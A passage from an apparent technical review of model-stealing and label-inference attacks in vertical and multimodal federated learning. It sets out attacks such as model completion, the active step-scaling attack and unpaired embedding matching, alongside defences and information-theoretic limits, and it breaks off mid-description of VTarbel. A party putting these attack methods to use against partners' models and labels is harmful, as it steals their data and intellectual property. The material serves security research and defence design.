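*Robust and IP-Protecting Vertical Federated Learning against Unexpected Quitting of Parties* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2023) also gives each of two parties half of every CIFAR-10 image. A client that completed its bottom model with 400 labels reached 58.02% accuracy. The same client reached 59.73% when it trained from scratch with labels for the whole training set, so the joint training helped it nearly as much as the remaining labels, about 49,600, would have. The joint model reached 74.53%, and much of that lead depends on the other half of each image, which the client lacks however many labels it has.

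In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, too, the attack was weaker when the client had a smaller share of the features. On Criteo, a client with an eighth of the features could hardly infer labels with the passive method, while one with more than 35% got above 65% accuracy.

### Making the top model rely on the attacker

In the active form of the attack, the client interferes with the training so that the top model comes to depend more on its embeddings. It does this by taking larger steps when it updates its own parameters. Simply raising the learning rate would make the parameters overshoot, so Fu and colleagues adjust each step to the previous one. If v is the new smoothed gradient for a parameter and v_last is the step taken before, the client computes

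r = 1 + γ·v / v_last

and takes a step of r·v_last, with r held between a minimum and a maximum. They set γ to 1. If the gradient is the same as last time, r is 2 and the step doubles, as far as the maximum allows. If the gradient has reversed, r drops to its minimum. The client's bottom model therefore learns faster than its partner's, and the top model learns to use whichever embedding is more informative early on.

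On new cases, the active attack beat the passive one by less than two points on four of the six datasets, by 3.8 on CIFAR-100 and by 5.6 on CINIC-10. It helps more when the client has few of the features. With an eighth of the Criteo features, it raised the client's accuracy to around 60%. The server would struggle to notice the attack from the joint model's accuracy, which fell by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and rose by 1.6 on the tissue images.

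Having more partners weakens the attack, but a client can compensate by using features that overlap with a partner's. With ten parties sharing the tissue images, the active attack had an F1 score of 64.46%, which rose to 76.38% when the attacker secretly added two overlapping features.

### Does the bottom model learn the labels?

In March 2026, a group of researchers disputed the usual explanation for these results. They argue that bottom models mostly extract features and that the top model learns which features go with which label. In their view, model completion succeeds only because inputs that look alike in the benchmarks also share a label. For example, images of the digit 7 look alike, so any good description of one comes close to revealing its label.

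To test this, they kept the images but changed the classification task. Each of five datasets got three new tasks, all with fewer classes than the original. One of the MNIST tasks was to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and one of the CIFAR-10 tasks merged the ten classes into five pairs, such as cats with dogs and cars with trucks. The joint model's accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of its original value, but the reported accuracy of model completion fell steeply. On MNIST, it fell from 93.90% on the original task to 47.07%, 27.26% and 18.66% on the new ones, with the lowest figure for the odd-or-even task.

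But 18.66% isn't the share of digits that the attacker got right. Since guessing is easier with fewer classes, the critics divided each accuracy by the chance level of the new task and multiplied it by the chance level of the old one. In their own example, an attacker with 40% on odd and even gets 40 ÷ 50 × 10 = 8%. On that scale a perfect attacker gets only 20%. For a dataset with ten original classes and a new task with k classes, one can undo the conversion:

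raw accuracy = reported accuracy × 10 / k.

The following table does this for the two tasks just described. It includes the critics' other attack, which groups the embeddings into clusters:

| Task | Classes | Highest possible score | Completion, reported | Completion, raw | Clustering, reported | Clustering, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original | 10 | 100% | 93.90% | 93.9% | 85.54% | 85.5% |
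| MNIST, odd or even | 2 | 20% | 18.66% | 93.3% | 17.00% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 10 | 100% | 29.62% | 29.6% | 18.66% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-10, five pairs | 5 | 50% | 23.52% | 47.0% | 17.29% | 34.6% |

Without the rescaling, the collapse on MNIST disappears, and a client could tell odd digits from even ones about as often as it could name the digit. The critics didn't apply the same rescaling to the joint model's accuracy, which would have dropped from 97% to between 19% and 20%.

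Raw accuracy somewhat overstates how well the attacker does on the new tasks, because they are easier to guess. A fairer measure is the attacker's improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement, (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k) for accuracy a on k classes. For completion on MNIST, this share falls from 93% to 87%, and on CIFAR-10 it rises from 22% to 34%. Neither result fits the claim that the attack fails once features and labels no longer line up.

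The other scores mean little without the number of classes. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, completion falls from 64.53% to a reported 14.53%. That would be a raw accuracy of 72.7% with two classes and 48.4% with three, so there may be a real decline. On the four ten-class datasets, every completion score stays above the 10% that guessing would give, although the critics also write that the attacks dropped below random guessing on some data. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, the lowest completion score is 7.29%, but the full collection has 43 classes, for which the chance level is 2.3%.

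The MNIST result also suggests that the bottom model learned something about the new labels. The attack that clusters embeddings separated odd digits from even ones with 85% accuracy. Odd digits don't look alike as a group, so the attack would have had trouble doing this unless joint training had already moved the odd and even embeddings apart. Completion is weaker evidence, since a classifier with enough labelled cases could learn that 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 belong together.

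### Why depth cannot add information

The critics support their view with a proof that each layer contains more information about the label than the one before. Let X be the client's features, T1 the output of its first layer and Y the label. The mutual information I(T1; Y) measures how much knowing T1 reduces the uncertainty about Y. According to the proof,

I(X; Y) ≤ I(T1; Y) ≤ I(T2; Y) ≤ ...

This can't be right in general. The first layer computes T1 from X and from nothing else about the patient, so it can lose information about the label but can't add any. The chain rule for mutual information makes this precise:

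I(T1; Y) + I(X; Y | T1) = I(X; Y) + I(T1; Y | X).

The last term is zero because X determines T1. Mutual information is never negative, so I(T1; Y) ≤ I(X; Y), which is the data-processing inequality. The critics instead set I(X; Y | T1) to zero, which assumes that the layer loses nothing relevant and makes the two quantities equal. For the server's layers, they cite the data-processing inequality but reverse its direction. Information about the label can increase only where the top model brings in the other clients' embeddings.

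The critics also measured mutual information, and their estimates rise from layer to layer. They can rise because an estimate from a limited number of cases only picks up information in a form that the method can detect. For example, the pixels of a digit determine whether it is odd, but no simple rule can work that out from the pixels. After several layers, a single number might be enough to tell. The rising estimates therefore reflect how easily the label can be read off, which an attacker with forty labelled cases depends on.

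### Moving the cut layer

If labels are easier to read in later layers, the server can protect them by keeping more layers for itself. The critics moved the cut layer forward by three layers while leaving the whole network the same size. These results are plain accuracies on the original tasks:

| Dataset | Completion, cut at second-to-last layer | Completion, cut at fifth-to-last layer | Clustering, second-to-last | Clustering, fifth-to-last |
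|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.46% | 93.90% | 94.72% | 85.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.22% | 29.20% | 37.93% | 18.66% |
| CINIC-10 | 52.75% | 26.48% | 44.31% | 13.78% |
| SVHN | 83.94% | 64.53% | 72.96% | 20.50% |
| GTSRB | 79.82% | 64.65% | 55.50% | 36.33% |

Moving the cut barely changed the joint model's accuracy, which rose slightly on most datasets. The critics write that attack accuracy fell by more than half on most datasets. This is true of clustering, but completion is harder to stop. It lost about half its accuracy on CINIC-10, between a fifth and a third on CIFAR-10, SVHN and GTSRB, and very little on MNIST. The table doesn't include models trained from scratch on the same labels, so it doesn't show how much of the client's remaining accuracy comes from the joint training.

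The critics advise against moving the cut too far, because of the risk to the clients' raw data that Li and colleagues measured.

Their warning about convenient benchmarks still partly holds. *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that explicitly assumes examples with similar features tend to share a label. The client sorts its own data into as many clusters as there are classes. It then tries different assignments of labels to clusters and keeps the one whose first training gradients best match those from the server. Ten classes allow 3,628,800 assignments, but a version that works with pairs of classes needs only on the order of n³ trials for n classes. The attack needs no labelled cases and barely relies on the trained bottom model. Readmission is a less convenient target, because patients who return within a year probably don't form a visible group on a chest scan.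 The hospital might therefore gain less from either attack than the image benchmarks suggest.

### Pushing embeddings towards the boundary

A server can also try to protect itself without changing the cut, by altering the gradients it returns. Fu and colleagues tried adding noise, dropping small values, combining these methods, and rounding the gradients to a few levels. Rounding worked best, but reducing the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 25% still lowered the joint model's accuracy from 81% to around 60%. The attack and the joint model both depend on the quality of the client's bottom model. *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) covers a wider range of protections and attacks. There, existing methods could stop most attempts to infer labels, but model completion remained difficult to prevent.

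*Protecting Split Learning by Potential Energy Loss* proposes arranging the embeddings so that it takes many cases to find the decision boundary. The server, which learns from the whole training set, should still be able to find it, but a thief with only a few labelled cases should not.

Suppose the embeddings are points on a circle, with patients who will return on the right half and the others on the left. If every point lies within 20 degrees of due right or due left, a thief whose boundary is tilted by 30 degrees still classifies every patient correctly. If the points are instead spread evenly within 20 degrees of the two ends of the true boundary, the same tilt misclassifies half of the patients. The thief's boundary is also likely to be worse in the second case, because a few points scattered along the edge of a class are a poor guide to its centre.

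To spread the embeddings out, the method treats those of the same class like electric charges that repel each other. It adds the following term to the training loss, multiplied by a weight α:

sum of 1 / distance(z, z′) over all pairs of embeddings z and z′ with the same label.

The term is large when two such embeddings are close, so training pushes them apart. This alone might just make all the embeddings larger, so a normalisation step keeps them on a sphere, and the method measures distance as the angle between them.

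The tests used three image datasets and one text dataset, with the model cut at the last dense layer, where the embeddings are most revealing. When the joint model was equally accurate, completion was clearly less accurate with the repulsion than with distance correlation or random label flipping. In many settings the bottom model gave the thief no advantage over training from scratch. Clustering the embeddings worked worse than clustering the raw inputs in every test. However, stronger protection usually also lowered the joint model's accuracy, and the method protects only the finished model, not the gradients during training. The client in these tests held all the features, so the tests don't show how the repulsion affects a client with only one modality.

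### When a party quits

Completion is most useful to a client after it leaves the partnership, and its departure also causes problems for the remaining parties. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the server held the labels and half of each CIFAR-10 image. When the client quit, the server replaced the missing embedding with zeros. Accuracy fell from 74.53% to 51.24% because the top model relied on combinations of the two embeddings. The server could have reached 62.84% by training alone from the start.

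Their remedy, Party-wise Dropout, prepares the top model for this. In each training step, the server ignores the client's embedding with probability p. On CIFAR-100, they measured:

| p | Accuracy with both parties | Accuracy after the client quits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.95% | 26.65% |
| 0.05 | 44.58% | 32.01% |
| 0.3 | 42.11% | 33.05% |
| 0.5 | 40.29% | 33.85% |

A server training alone would have reached 34.02%. A small p gives most of the protection with very little loss of accuracy. Valdeira, Wang and Chi (2025), in *Vertical Federated Learning with Missing Features During Training and Inference*, also design for absent parties, since in practice many cases lack some client's features.

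Training a joint model to work without some of its parties could also make it easier to steal. Suppose the institute sometimes ignores the insurer's embedding during training. In those steps it must predict from the hospital's embedding alone, which should make h1 easier to complete afterwards. Ignoring the hospital's embedding doesn't train h1 in this way. Sun and colleagues dropped only the client that later attacks, so their experiments don't measure this risk.

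In the paper's table, keeping the model after the client quits never helps the server do better than it could have done alone, because it already had the labels. A client that starts without labels gains far more, reaching 58.02% with 400 labels.

Sun and colleagues therefore add a defence called DIMIP, which tries to remove all information about the label from the client's embedding. The server trains an extra classifier to predict the label from that embedding alone, and sends back gradients that push the bottom model to make this classifier fail while still helping the joint prediction. Both goals can be met at once. For example, suppose the scan and the record each reduce to a 0 or a 1, equally often, and a patient returns exactly when the two differ. The two numbers together then determine whether the patient returns, even though neither helps predict it alone.

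On CIFAR-10, DIMIP cut the accuracy of model completion to 10%, the level of guessing, and lowered the joint model's accuracy by less than two points. The four gradient-altering methods that Fu and colleagues had tried lowered the joint model's accuracy by more than 12 points for the same effect. DIMIP also worked in combination with Party-wise Dropout. *Complementary Knowledge Distillation for Robust and Privacy-Preserving Model Serving* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2024) pursues the same two goals by teaching the clients only the label information that the server's own local model lacks.

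Even when Sun and colleagues gave the attacker the entire labelled training set, model completion did no better than guessing, and the defence lowered the joint model's accuracy by less than three points. But a client with all those labels could ignore its bottom model, train from scratch and reach 59.73%. The attacker in this test apparently froze the bottom model and trained only a new classifier, as did the attacker in the potential energy experiments. Fu and colleagues let their attacker retrain the bottom model as well. A client could also discard the bottom model's last few layers and complete the model from an earlier layer, where the defence may have left useful features.

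## When does holding some of the modalities let a party copy the whole model?

The hospital can complete its bottom model to get a classifier for scans, but the joint model classifies scans and insurance records together. How much the two models differ depends on what the records add to the scans, and how far the hospital can reduce that difference depends on what it has seen of the records. *Multimodal Federated Learning* (Peng, Bian and colleagues, 2025) suggests that partial exposure of several modalities makes theft easier, but it leaves both questions open.

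### Three meanings of partial exposure

The hospital may have only one modality, its scans, and perhaps the joint model's predictions for past patients. It can use these to copy whatever part of the joint model's behaviour is predictable from a scan.

The hospital may also see the insurer's embeddings, as in the protocol that Peng and colleagues describe, where the server sends them to every client. For each past patient, the hospital then has a scan, the embedding of the matching record and a prediction. From these it can learn how the joint model combines scans with embeddings, even if the server keeps the top model secret. For a new patient, however, it still lacks both the record and the insurer's bottom model.

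Finally, the hospital and the insurer may pool their modalities and bottom models, so that they lack only the top model. They can then choose complete inputs, like a customer of an online prediction service, and copy the whole joint function. An attacker who finds matched scans and records elsewhere, and can get the joint model's answers for them, doesn't need the insurer's help. But if a third client with laboratory results stays out of the pool, the hospital and the insurer are again like a single party with one modality, though a larger one.

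### The best copy from one modality

The joint model's output is Y = f(A, B), where A is the attacker's modality and B is everything the attacker lacks. A surrogate that receives only A can't distinguish two cases with the same A.

Suppose 100 patients have indistinguishable scans, and the joint model, which also uses their records, predicts that 70 of them will return. A surrogate that answers "return" for all 100 agrees with the joint model 70 times. One that answers "return" for a random 70 of them agrees only about 58 times. The best surrogate therefore gives the joint model's most likely answer for each value of A:

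f*(a) = the answer y with the highest P(Y = y | A = a),

and the highest possible fidelity is

the average over a of max_y P(Y = y | A = a).

More queries bring an attacker closer to this limit but never past it. Guessing the record from the scan doesn't help either, because the guess is a function of the scan. The limit applies to new cases that come from the same population as the old ones and whose B the attacker lacks.

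A surrogate trained on probabilities has a slightly different target from one trained on labels. Its cross-entropy loss is smallest when it returns the average of the joint model's probabilities over all the records that occur with a given scan. Suppose three patients have the same scan, and the joint model gives them probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.01, so it predicts yes, yes and no. The average is 0.34, so the surrogate predicts no for all three and agrees with the joint model once. A surrogate trained on the labels would predict yes and agree twice. But if the joint model's probabilities are right, about one of the three patients will return, so "no" is the more accurate prediction. Probabilities are usually more useful to a thief than labels, but here training on them makes the surrogate more accurate and lowers its fidelity to the joint model.

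### Four models with one-bit modalities

The limit is easy to work out when A and B are single bits, each 0 or 1 equally often. AND outputs 1 only if both bits are 1, and XOR outputs 1 if exactly one bit is 1.

| Joint model's output | Relation between A and B | Highest fidelity with A | Highest fidelity without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Equal in 90% of cases | 90% | 50% |
| B | Independent | 50% | 50% |
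| A AND B | Independent | 75% | 75% |
| A XOR B | Independent | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, the joint model does not use A, but the owner of A can still copy 90% of its answers. The surrogate uses A as a stand-in for B. If the relation between A and B changed, for instance in a different city, the surrogate would fail while the joint model would keep working.

For AND, the output is always 0 when A is 0 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when A is 1, so an attacker who holds only A can reach a fidelity of at most ½·1 + ½·½ = 75%. Always answering 0 also gives 75%, because the output is 0 in three quarters of all cases. With A, the attacker knows which answers are certain but cannot get more of them right. A reported fidelity therefore means little unless it is compared with that of the best constant answer.

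### What old outputs reveal

If the attacker also observes the joint model's outputs, it can learn something about B. With XOR, it can work out B for every past case. For example, if A is 1 and the output is 0, B must be 1. With AND, the output reveals B only when A is 1, because when A is 0 the output is 0 whatever B is.

Mutual information puts this into numbers. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. I(A; Y) is the amount that A tells the attacker about the output, and I(B; Y | A) is the amount that the output tells someone who already knows A about B. The AND model outputs 1 in a quarter of cases, which makes its output uncertain by 0.811 bits. Someone who knows A has no uncertainty left half of the time and a full bit the other half, or 0.5 bits on average, so I(A; Y) is 0.311. The same calculation for the other models gives:

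| Joint model's output | Told by A about the output | Told by the output about B, given A |
|---|---|---|
| B, equal to A in 90% of cases | 0.531 bits | 0.469 bits |
| B, independent of A | 0 | 1 bit |
| A AND B | 0.311 bits | 0.5 bits |
| A XOR B | 0 | 1 bit |

The last column measures both how uncertain the output remains once A is known and how much the output then reveals about B. These amounts are equal because only B can still change the output for someone who knows A. The joint models that are hardest to copy from A are therefore also the ones whose outputs reveal the most about the other party's data.

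The number of bits of uncertainty doesn't by itself determine fidelity. The models in the first and third rows leave almost the same uncertainty, 0.469 and 0.5 bits, but allow 90% and 75% fidelity. In the first row, every case carries a small risk of error, while for AND, all the uncertainty is in half of the cases.

To work out B from the outputs, the attacker also has to know the rule. To someone who has only A and the XOR model's outputs, those outputs look like coin tosses unrelated to A, which is what the second model produces. The client knows the rule under the protocol of Peng and colleagues because it receives the top model. Real records are also much larger than one bit, and a yes-or-no prediction reveals at most one bit about each. An exact probability can reveal more, and attacks that infer another party's features exploit this.

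If the target is an XOR model, a hospital could therefore capture complementary representations and reconstruct the target's logic, as Peng and colleagues feared, and still not have a useful copy. Even if it recovered B for a thousand past patients and knew the rule perfectly, it would be right only half the time for new patients whose B it didn't have.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

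What A tells an attacker about the output may or may not duplicate what B would have told. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced partial information decomposition to separate the two. An older measure, interaction information, lumps redundancy and synergy together and can come out negative. The decomposition has four parts, none of them negative. In the plain statement of *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026), they are:

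- redundancy R, information about the output that A and B both carry
- uniqueness U_A and U_B, information that only A or only B carries
- synergy S, information that appears only when A and B are combined.

They satisfy

I(A, B; Y) = R + U_A + U_B + S,

I(A; Y) = R + U_A,

I(B; Y) = R + U_B.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives I(B; Y | A) = U_B + S. The owner of A can copy the part of the model that corresponds to R + U_A, but not the part that corresponds to U_B + S.

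Three equations can't fix four unknowns, so one of the parts needs a definition of its own. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, use one that considers every imaginable population in which A relates to Y as it really does, and B relates to Y as it really does, but A and B may relate to each other in any way. Synergy is the real total information minus the smallest total in any of these populations. By this definition the four models come apart neatly:

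| Joint model's output | R | U_A | U_B | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, equal to A in 90% of cases | 0.531 | 0 | 0.469 | 0 |
| B, independent of A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A AND B | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A XOR B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The owner of A is equally unable to copy the second and fourth models. The owner of B can copy the second perfectly, because it relies on information unique to B, but cannot copy the fourth at all, because it relies on synergy between A and B.

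AND has 0.311 bits of redundancy even though A and B are independent, because seeing a 0 in either one is enough to know that the output is 0. Researchers have long argued about cases like this. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) found no agreement on how best to measure redundancy and synergy, and criticised Williams and Beer's measure. The dispute hardly matters for model stealing, because the sums R + U_A and U_B + S are ordinary mutual information and are the same under every definition that satisfies the equations.

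### How much real modalities overlap

Liang, Cheng and colleagues estimated the four parts for several public datasets. The last two columns of the following table are calculated from their estimates and give the share of the total that someone with a single modality has:

| Dataset | R | Larger U | Smaller U | S | With the stronger modality | With the weaker one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC (patient tables and sensor readings) | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.01 | 96% | 22% |
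| MOSEI (sentiment in videos) | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 91% | 35% |
| MUStARD (sarcasm in videos) | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 33% | 33% |
| VQA 2.0 (questions about photographs) | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0 | 4.92 | 25% | 12% |
| CLEVR (questions about drawn scenes) | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0 | 5.16 | 17% | 9% |

In MIMIC, a party that held the patient tables could do nearly everything alone, while a party that held only the sensor readings would depend on the one with the tables. Questions about pictures are at the other extreme, because a question such as what colour a car is can hardly ever be answered without the picture. Medical and financial partnerships are probably closer to MIMIC, but how much a partner could do alone depends greatly on whether it holds the strong modality.

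The estimates are rough. For ENRICO, a set of mobile app screens, Liang, Cheng and colleagues give a synergy of 0.34 bits. *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data* (Liang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) repeats that figure in its text but lists 1.02 in a table. Estimating synergy for images and recordings requires first sorting them into a limited number of groups or passing them through a neural network, and the result depends on how this is done.

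The estimates are also based on the correct answers, but a thief copies a model, and the model may not have learned everything in its data. Synergy was the hardest part to learn. Across ten kinds of multimodal model, Liang, Cheng and colleagues found an average of 0.21 bits of synergy in the predictions, compared with 0.41 bits of redundancy. A joint model that has missed most of the synergy is easier to copy from one modality than the table suggests.

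They also checked what happens to trained models when a modality goes missing, which is close to the position of a client that leaves with its own data. The loss of performance was strongly correlated (0.8) with the unique information in the missing modality. Where that unique information was almost zero, the loss correlated with synergy instead (0.73) and had almost no correlation with redundancy (0.01). These results match what the sum U_B + S predicts.

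A model that uses only one modality is often almost as accurate as one that uses them all. Liang, Ling and colleagues compared the best model of each kind. The accuracies were 82% and 88% on MOSEI, 74% and 79% on MUStARD, 47% and 51% on ENRICO, and 92% for both on MIMIC. A partner with the right modality could therefore offer a service almost as good as the original, if it had enough labels to train on. Fidelity to the original model may be much worse. Two models that are right 82% and 88% of the time disagree on at least 6% of cases, and could disagree on as many as 30%.

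### What a second modality adds

Gaining another modality can't lower the highest fidelity an attacker can reach, since the attacker can ignore the new modality, but it may not raise it either. Suppose three parties each hold one independent fair bit, and the joint model outputs the majority value. A party with one bit can match 75% of the outputs by repeating that bit. Two parties who pool their bits also reach only 75%, because they know the output when their bits agree, which happens half the time, and have to guess it otherwise. Adding the third bit raises the fidelity to 100%.

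Information about the output rises more steadily, from 0.19 bits with one modality to 0.5 with two and 1 with all three. Two parties together know which half of the cases they can predict with certainty, so they could sell those predictions and decline the rest. If the model instead outputs whether the number of ones is odd, a coalition learns nothing about the output until the last party joins.

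A second modality also adds little when it mostly repeats the first. It adds the most when it carries unique information or completes a combination that the model relies on. This is a fair reading of "complementary", but it means that Peng and colleagues' claim depends on the task and the modalities, not just on how many modalities there are.

Pooling works best if the parties can match their cases. Liang, Ling and colleagues study what one can learn without labelled examples of both modalities together, using labelled examples of each modality separately and unlabelled examples of both. For example, the hospital and the insurer might each have predictions for their own patients, plus some matched scans and records without predictions. These data determine the redundancy and the uniqueness exactly, but they only give a range for the synergy.

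The one-bit models show how wide that range can be. For AND, the hospital's data contain no output of 1 when A is 0, and the insurer's contain none when B is 0, so an output of 1 must come from the combination (1, 1). Since that combination and the output 1 each occur in a quarter of all cases, the two parties can work out the entire rule. For XOR, each party sees outputs of 0 and 1 equally often, whatever the value of its own bit. Their data fit XOR and its opposite, a model that outputs 1 when the bits are equal, equally well. If they guess wrong, their copy will be wrong in every case. One matched case with its output would be enough to distinguish the two models.

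### Students that learn from a multimodal teacher

Knowledge distillation is very similar to surrogate training, but engineers do it with the model owner's consent. A student network learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher network outputs, usually while also learning from the correct labels. In cross-modal distillation, the teacher uses a modality that the student lacks. A student that receives only scans and learns from a teacher that receives both scans and records is in much the same position as the hospital.

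Xue, Gao and colleagues (2022) asked in *The Modality Focusing Hypothesis* whether a more accurate multimodal teacher produces a better one-modality student. They used AV-MNIST, which presents digits as images and sounds, and NYU Depth V2, which pairs indoor photographs with depth measurements. The student had only the sounds in the first dataset and only the photographs in the second.

| Teacher | AV-MNIST teacher | AV-MNIST student | NYU teacher | NYU student |
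|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.36% | – | 46.36% |
| Student's modality only | 84.57% | 70.10% | 46.36% | 48.00% |
| Both modalities | 91.61% | 69.73% | 51.00% | 47.78% |

(The NYU figures measure how well the predicted regions of an image overlap with the true ones.)

Adding images made the AV-MNIST teacher seven points more accurate, but made its sound-only student slightly worse. This fits the theory, since a student can't reproduce a distinction that its own modality doesn't contain. But the result doesn't show how accurate a sound-only student can be. The teacher that used only sounds reached 84.57%, far above the student's 70%, so something other than the missing images was limiting the student's accuracy.

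Xue and colleagues explain the result with their modality focusing hypothesis. They divide the features that decide the label into those common to both modalities and those specific to one. They expect the student to do better as γ, the common share of the features the teacher relies on, increases. In a test on artificial data with γ = 0.25, an ordinary teacher with 89.70% accuracy raised its student's accuracy from 59.29% to 59.46%. A second teacher, restricted to the common features, had 64.84% accuracy, but its student reached 61.01%.

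The effect can be much larger when a teacher relies on features that are less shared between the modalities. On RAVDESS, a set of emotional speech recordings, researchers used an audio teacher to train a student that received only images. The student reached 77.22% accuracy with the ordinary teacher and 78.28% after the researchers switched off the teacher's least shared features. Accuracy fell to 42.66% when they switched off the most shared features instead.

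*TALD* (2026), a recent distillation method, still cites the hypothesis as a reason for filtering what the teacher passes on. However, the formal version of the hypothesis leaves out synergy, which matters here. Its decision rule assumes that the decisive features of either modality are enough to determine the label, which rules out AND and XOR, where no single modality determines the label.

It also isn't obvious why features specific to the teacher should do harm. As in the example of the three patients with the same scan, a surrogate trained on probabilities learns the average over the unseen modality. With enough cases, the effect of anything missing from the student's input should average out like random noise. The harm probably comes from having too few cases, or from a student that fits the noise. If so, it would affect a thief with plenty of observed outputs less than it affected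 these students.

Xie, Xu and Sanguinetti (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Criteria for Knowledge Distillation in Multimodal Learning*, proposed a criterion that can be checked in advance. Distillation should help if the teacher's and the student's internal representations share more information with each other than the student's representation shares with the label. On MOSEI, where the condition held, a text teacher with 71.90% accuracy raised a video student from 62.33% to 63.43% and an audio student from 59.37% to 61.67%. On breast cancer data, a student that used gene copy numbers scored 0.456 alone and 0.504 with a teacher that used gene activity. When the researchers added enough noise to the teacher's input to reverse the inequality, the student scored 0.428.

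Their most dramatic result comes from blurred digits. Distillation raised the student's accuracy by about 3 points when the teacher's input was sharp, but lowered it by 46 when the input was strongly blurred. Blurring presumably also made the teacher's answers wrong, which would hurt any student, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of shared information. At a medium blur, the two amounts of information were practically equal, and distillation still lowered the student's accuracy by almost 18 points.

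The criterion can't be right in general. Suppose the scan and the record both reveal the patient's age, but nothing in the scan, including age, helps predict the outcome. The two representations then share a lot of information and the scan shares none with the label, so the condition holds, but no teacher could train a scan-only student to do better than guessing. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey of multimodal learning, notes that the proof covers only a special case with normally distributed data and a very small weight on the teacher's answers. Even in that case, the proof shows only that the condition is sufficient.

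Results also vary a good deal between datasets. *MST-Distill* (2025) found that multimodal teachers transferred knowledge well to every modality on RAVDESS and NYU Depth V2, but only to the visual one on a dataset of videos with sound. No choice of teacher was consistently best. After distillation between faces and voices, the model in *Cross-Modal Distillation For Widely Differing Modalities* (2025) could match the two, which suggests that it had learned features common to both.

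Distillation results are limited evidence about theft for two reasons. First, the students above also learned from correct labels, so the gain of one or two points measures what the teacher adds to those labels. A hospital without outcome labels would otherwise have no classifier, so the same outputs would help it far more. Second, the studies measure the students' accuracy, not their fidelity to the teacher.

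### Matching modalities without pairs

An attacker may have both modalities but no matched cases. For example, a hospital may have scans of its own patients but insurance records for other people. Parties inside the partnership don't have this problem because they match their patients before training begins. Matched data are hard to get outside the partnership, and several researchers have tried to do without them.

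Separately trained networks often arrange their embeddings in similar ways. If "dog" lies near "wolf" and far from "car" in one space, it probably does in the other too, even though the coordinates are unrelated. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity to translate text embeddings from one model into the space of another, without matched pairs or access to the first model. Its method, vec2vec, trains a translator to produce embeddings that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The translator must also preserve the distances between texts and recover the original embedding when it translates there and back.

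For most pairs of text models, over 90% of the translated embeddings were closer to the correct embedding than to any of about 8,000 others. From translated embeddings of company emails, the researchers could extract some information about as many as 80% of the emails. With 50,000 embeddings from the unknown model, 81% of the matches were correct, but with 10,000, only 1% were. The method also did much worse with CLIP, a model trained on both images and text. Between 0% and 72% of those matches were correct, depending on the other model and the direction of translation. Even the CLIP tests used only text as input.

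Matching images with text is harder. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, found that vec2vec did little better than chance at it. Their own method, GeoWarP, begins with groups of embeddings before it turns to single ones:

1. Sort the image embeddings into 30 clusters, and do the same with the text embeddings.
2. Pair the clusters so that the similarities among the image clusters resemble those among the text clusters as closely as possible. Repeat this with different random samples and average the results.
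3. Use the paired clusters to assign a provisional text to each image.
4. Find the rotation that best maps the images onto their assigned texts, then reassign the texts, and repeat both operations 100 times.

The quality measure is the share of candidate captions that lie closer to an image than its true caption does, so lower is better. Random guessing would score 0.5. GeoWarP averaged 0.154, so with 1,000 captions, about 154 would rank ahead of the correct one. CLIP, which learned from 400 million matched pairs, scores 0.0006. When the images and captions came from different collections, GeoWarP averaged 0.236.

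This is enough to tell broad categories apart. On average, matching the spaces picked the right class name for 47.4% of CIFAR-10 images, where chance is 10%, and the best reported combination of models reached 79.6%. With only 20 known pairs, GeoWarP equalled or beat five of seven other methods that were given 1,000. A hospital could probably find 20 matched records, since it files insurance claims itself.

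The method works only if the two spaces are arranged similarly. Across seven scientific fields, including medicine, a standard measure of that similarity explained 69% of the variation in success. But computing the measure requires matched cases, so an attacker who has none can't tell beforehand whether the matching will work.

Information shared between modalities can help an attacker copy a joint model whether or not it is related to the output. Suppose scans and records both reveal a patient's age to the day, and the output is the XOR of one bit from the scan and one from the record. Age doesn't help predict the output, but an attacker could use it to match most patients' scans to their records, then learn the rule from the matched cases. If scans and records shared no information, the attacker would have no common structure to match them by.

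An attacker can learn a rule this simple even from poorly matched pairs. If only 10% of the pairs are right and the rest are random, the XOR of the paired bits agrees with the output in 55% of cases, compared with 50% if all the pairs were random. With 1,000 pairs, chance alone would rarely produce that difference, so the attacker could tell XOR from its opposite. Copying a neural network with thousands of weights would take far more pairs, or much better matches.

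## What has been measured in systems with several modalities?

Peng and colleagues suggest that exposing more modalities makes theft easier, but searches of recent preprints turned up no direct test of this. One could train a joint model on scans, laboratory results and insurance records, then give one attacker the scans, another the scans and the laboratory results, and a third all three. Each attacker would train a surrogate with the same number of queries, and the experimenters would compare how often the surrogates agree with the joint model on new patients. Such an experiment may exist elsewhere, but the studies found so far either vary something other than the number of modalities or examine the theft of something other than a model.

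### A client that sees only predicted labels

The nearest experiment is by Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VTarbel*. Their attacker is a client that, like the hospital, has no outcomes. It also never sees a probability, because the server returns only the predicted class. After the joint training, the client builds a surrogate as follows:

1. It adds a new classifier to its trained bottom model, as in model completion.
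2. It sorts its own cases into as many clusters as there are classes and picks the cases from each cluster that best represent the whole collection.
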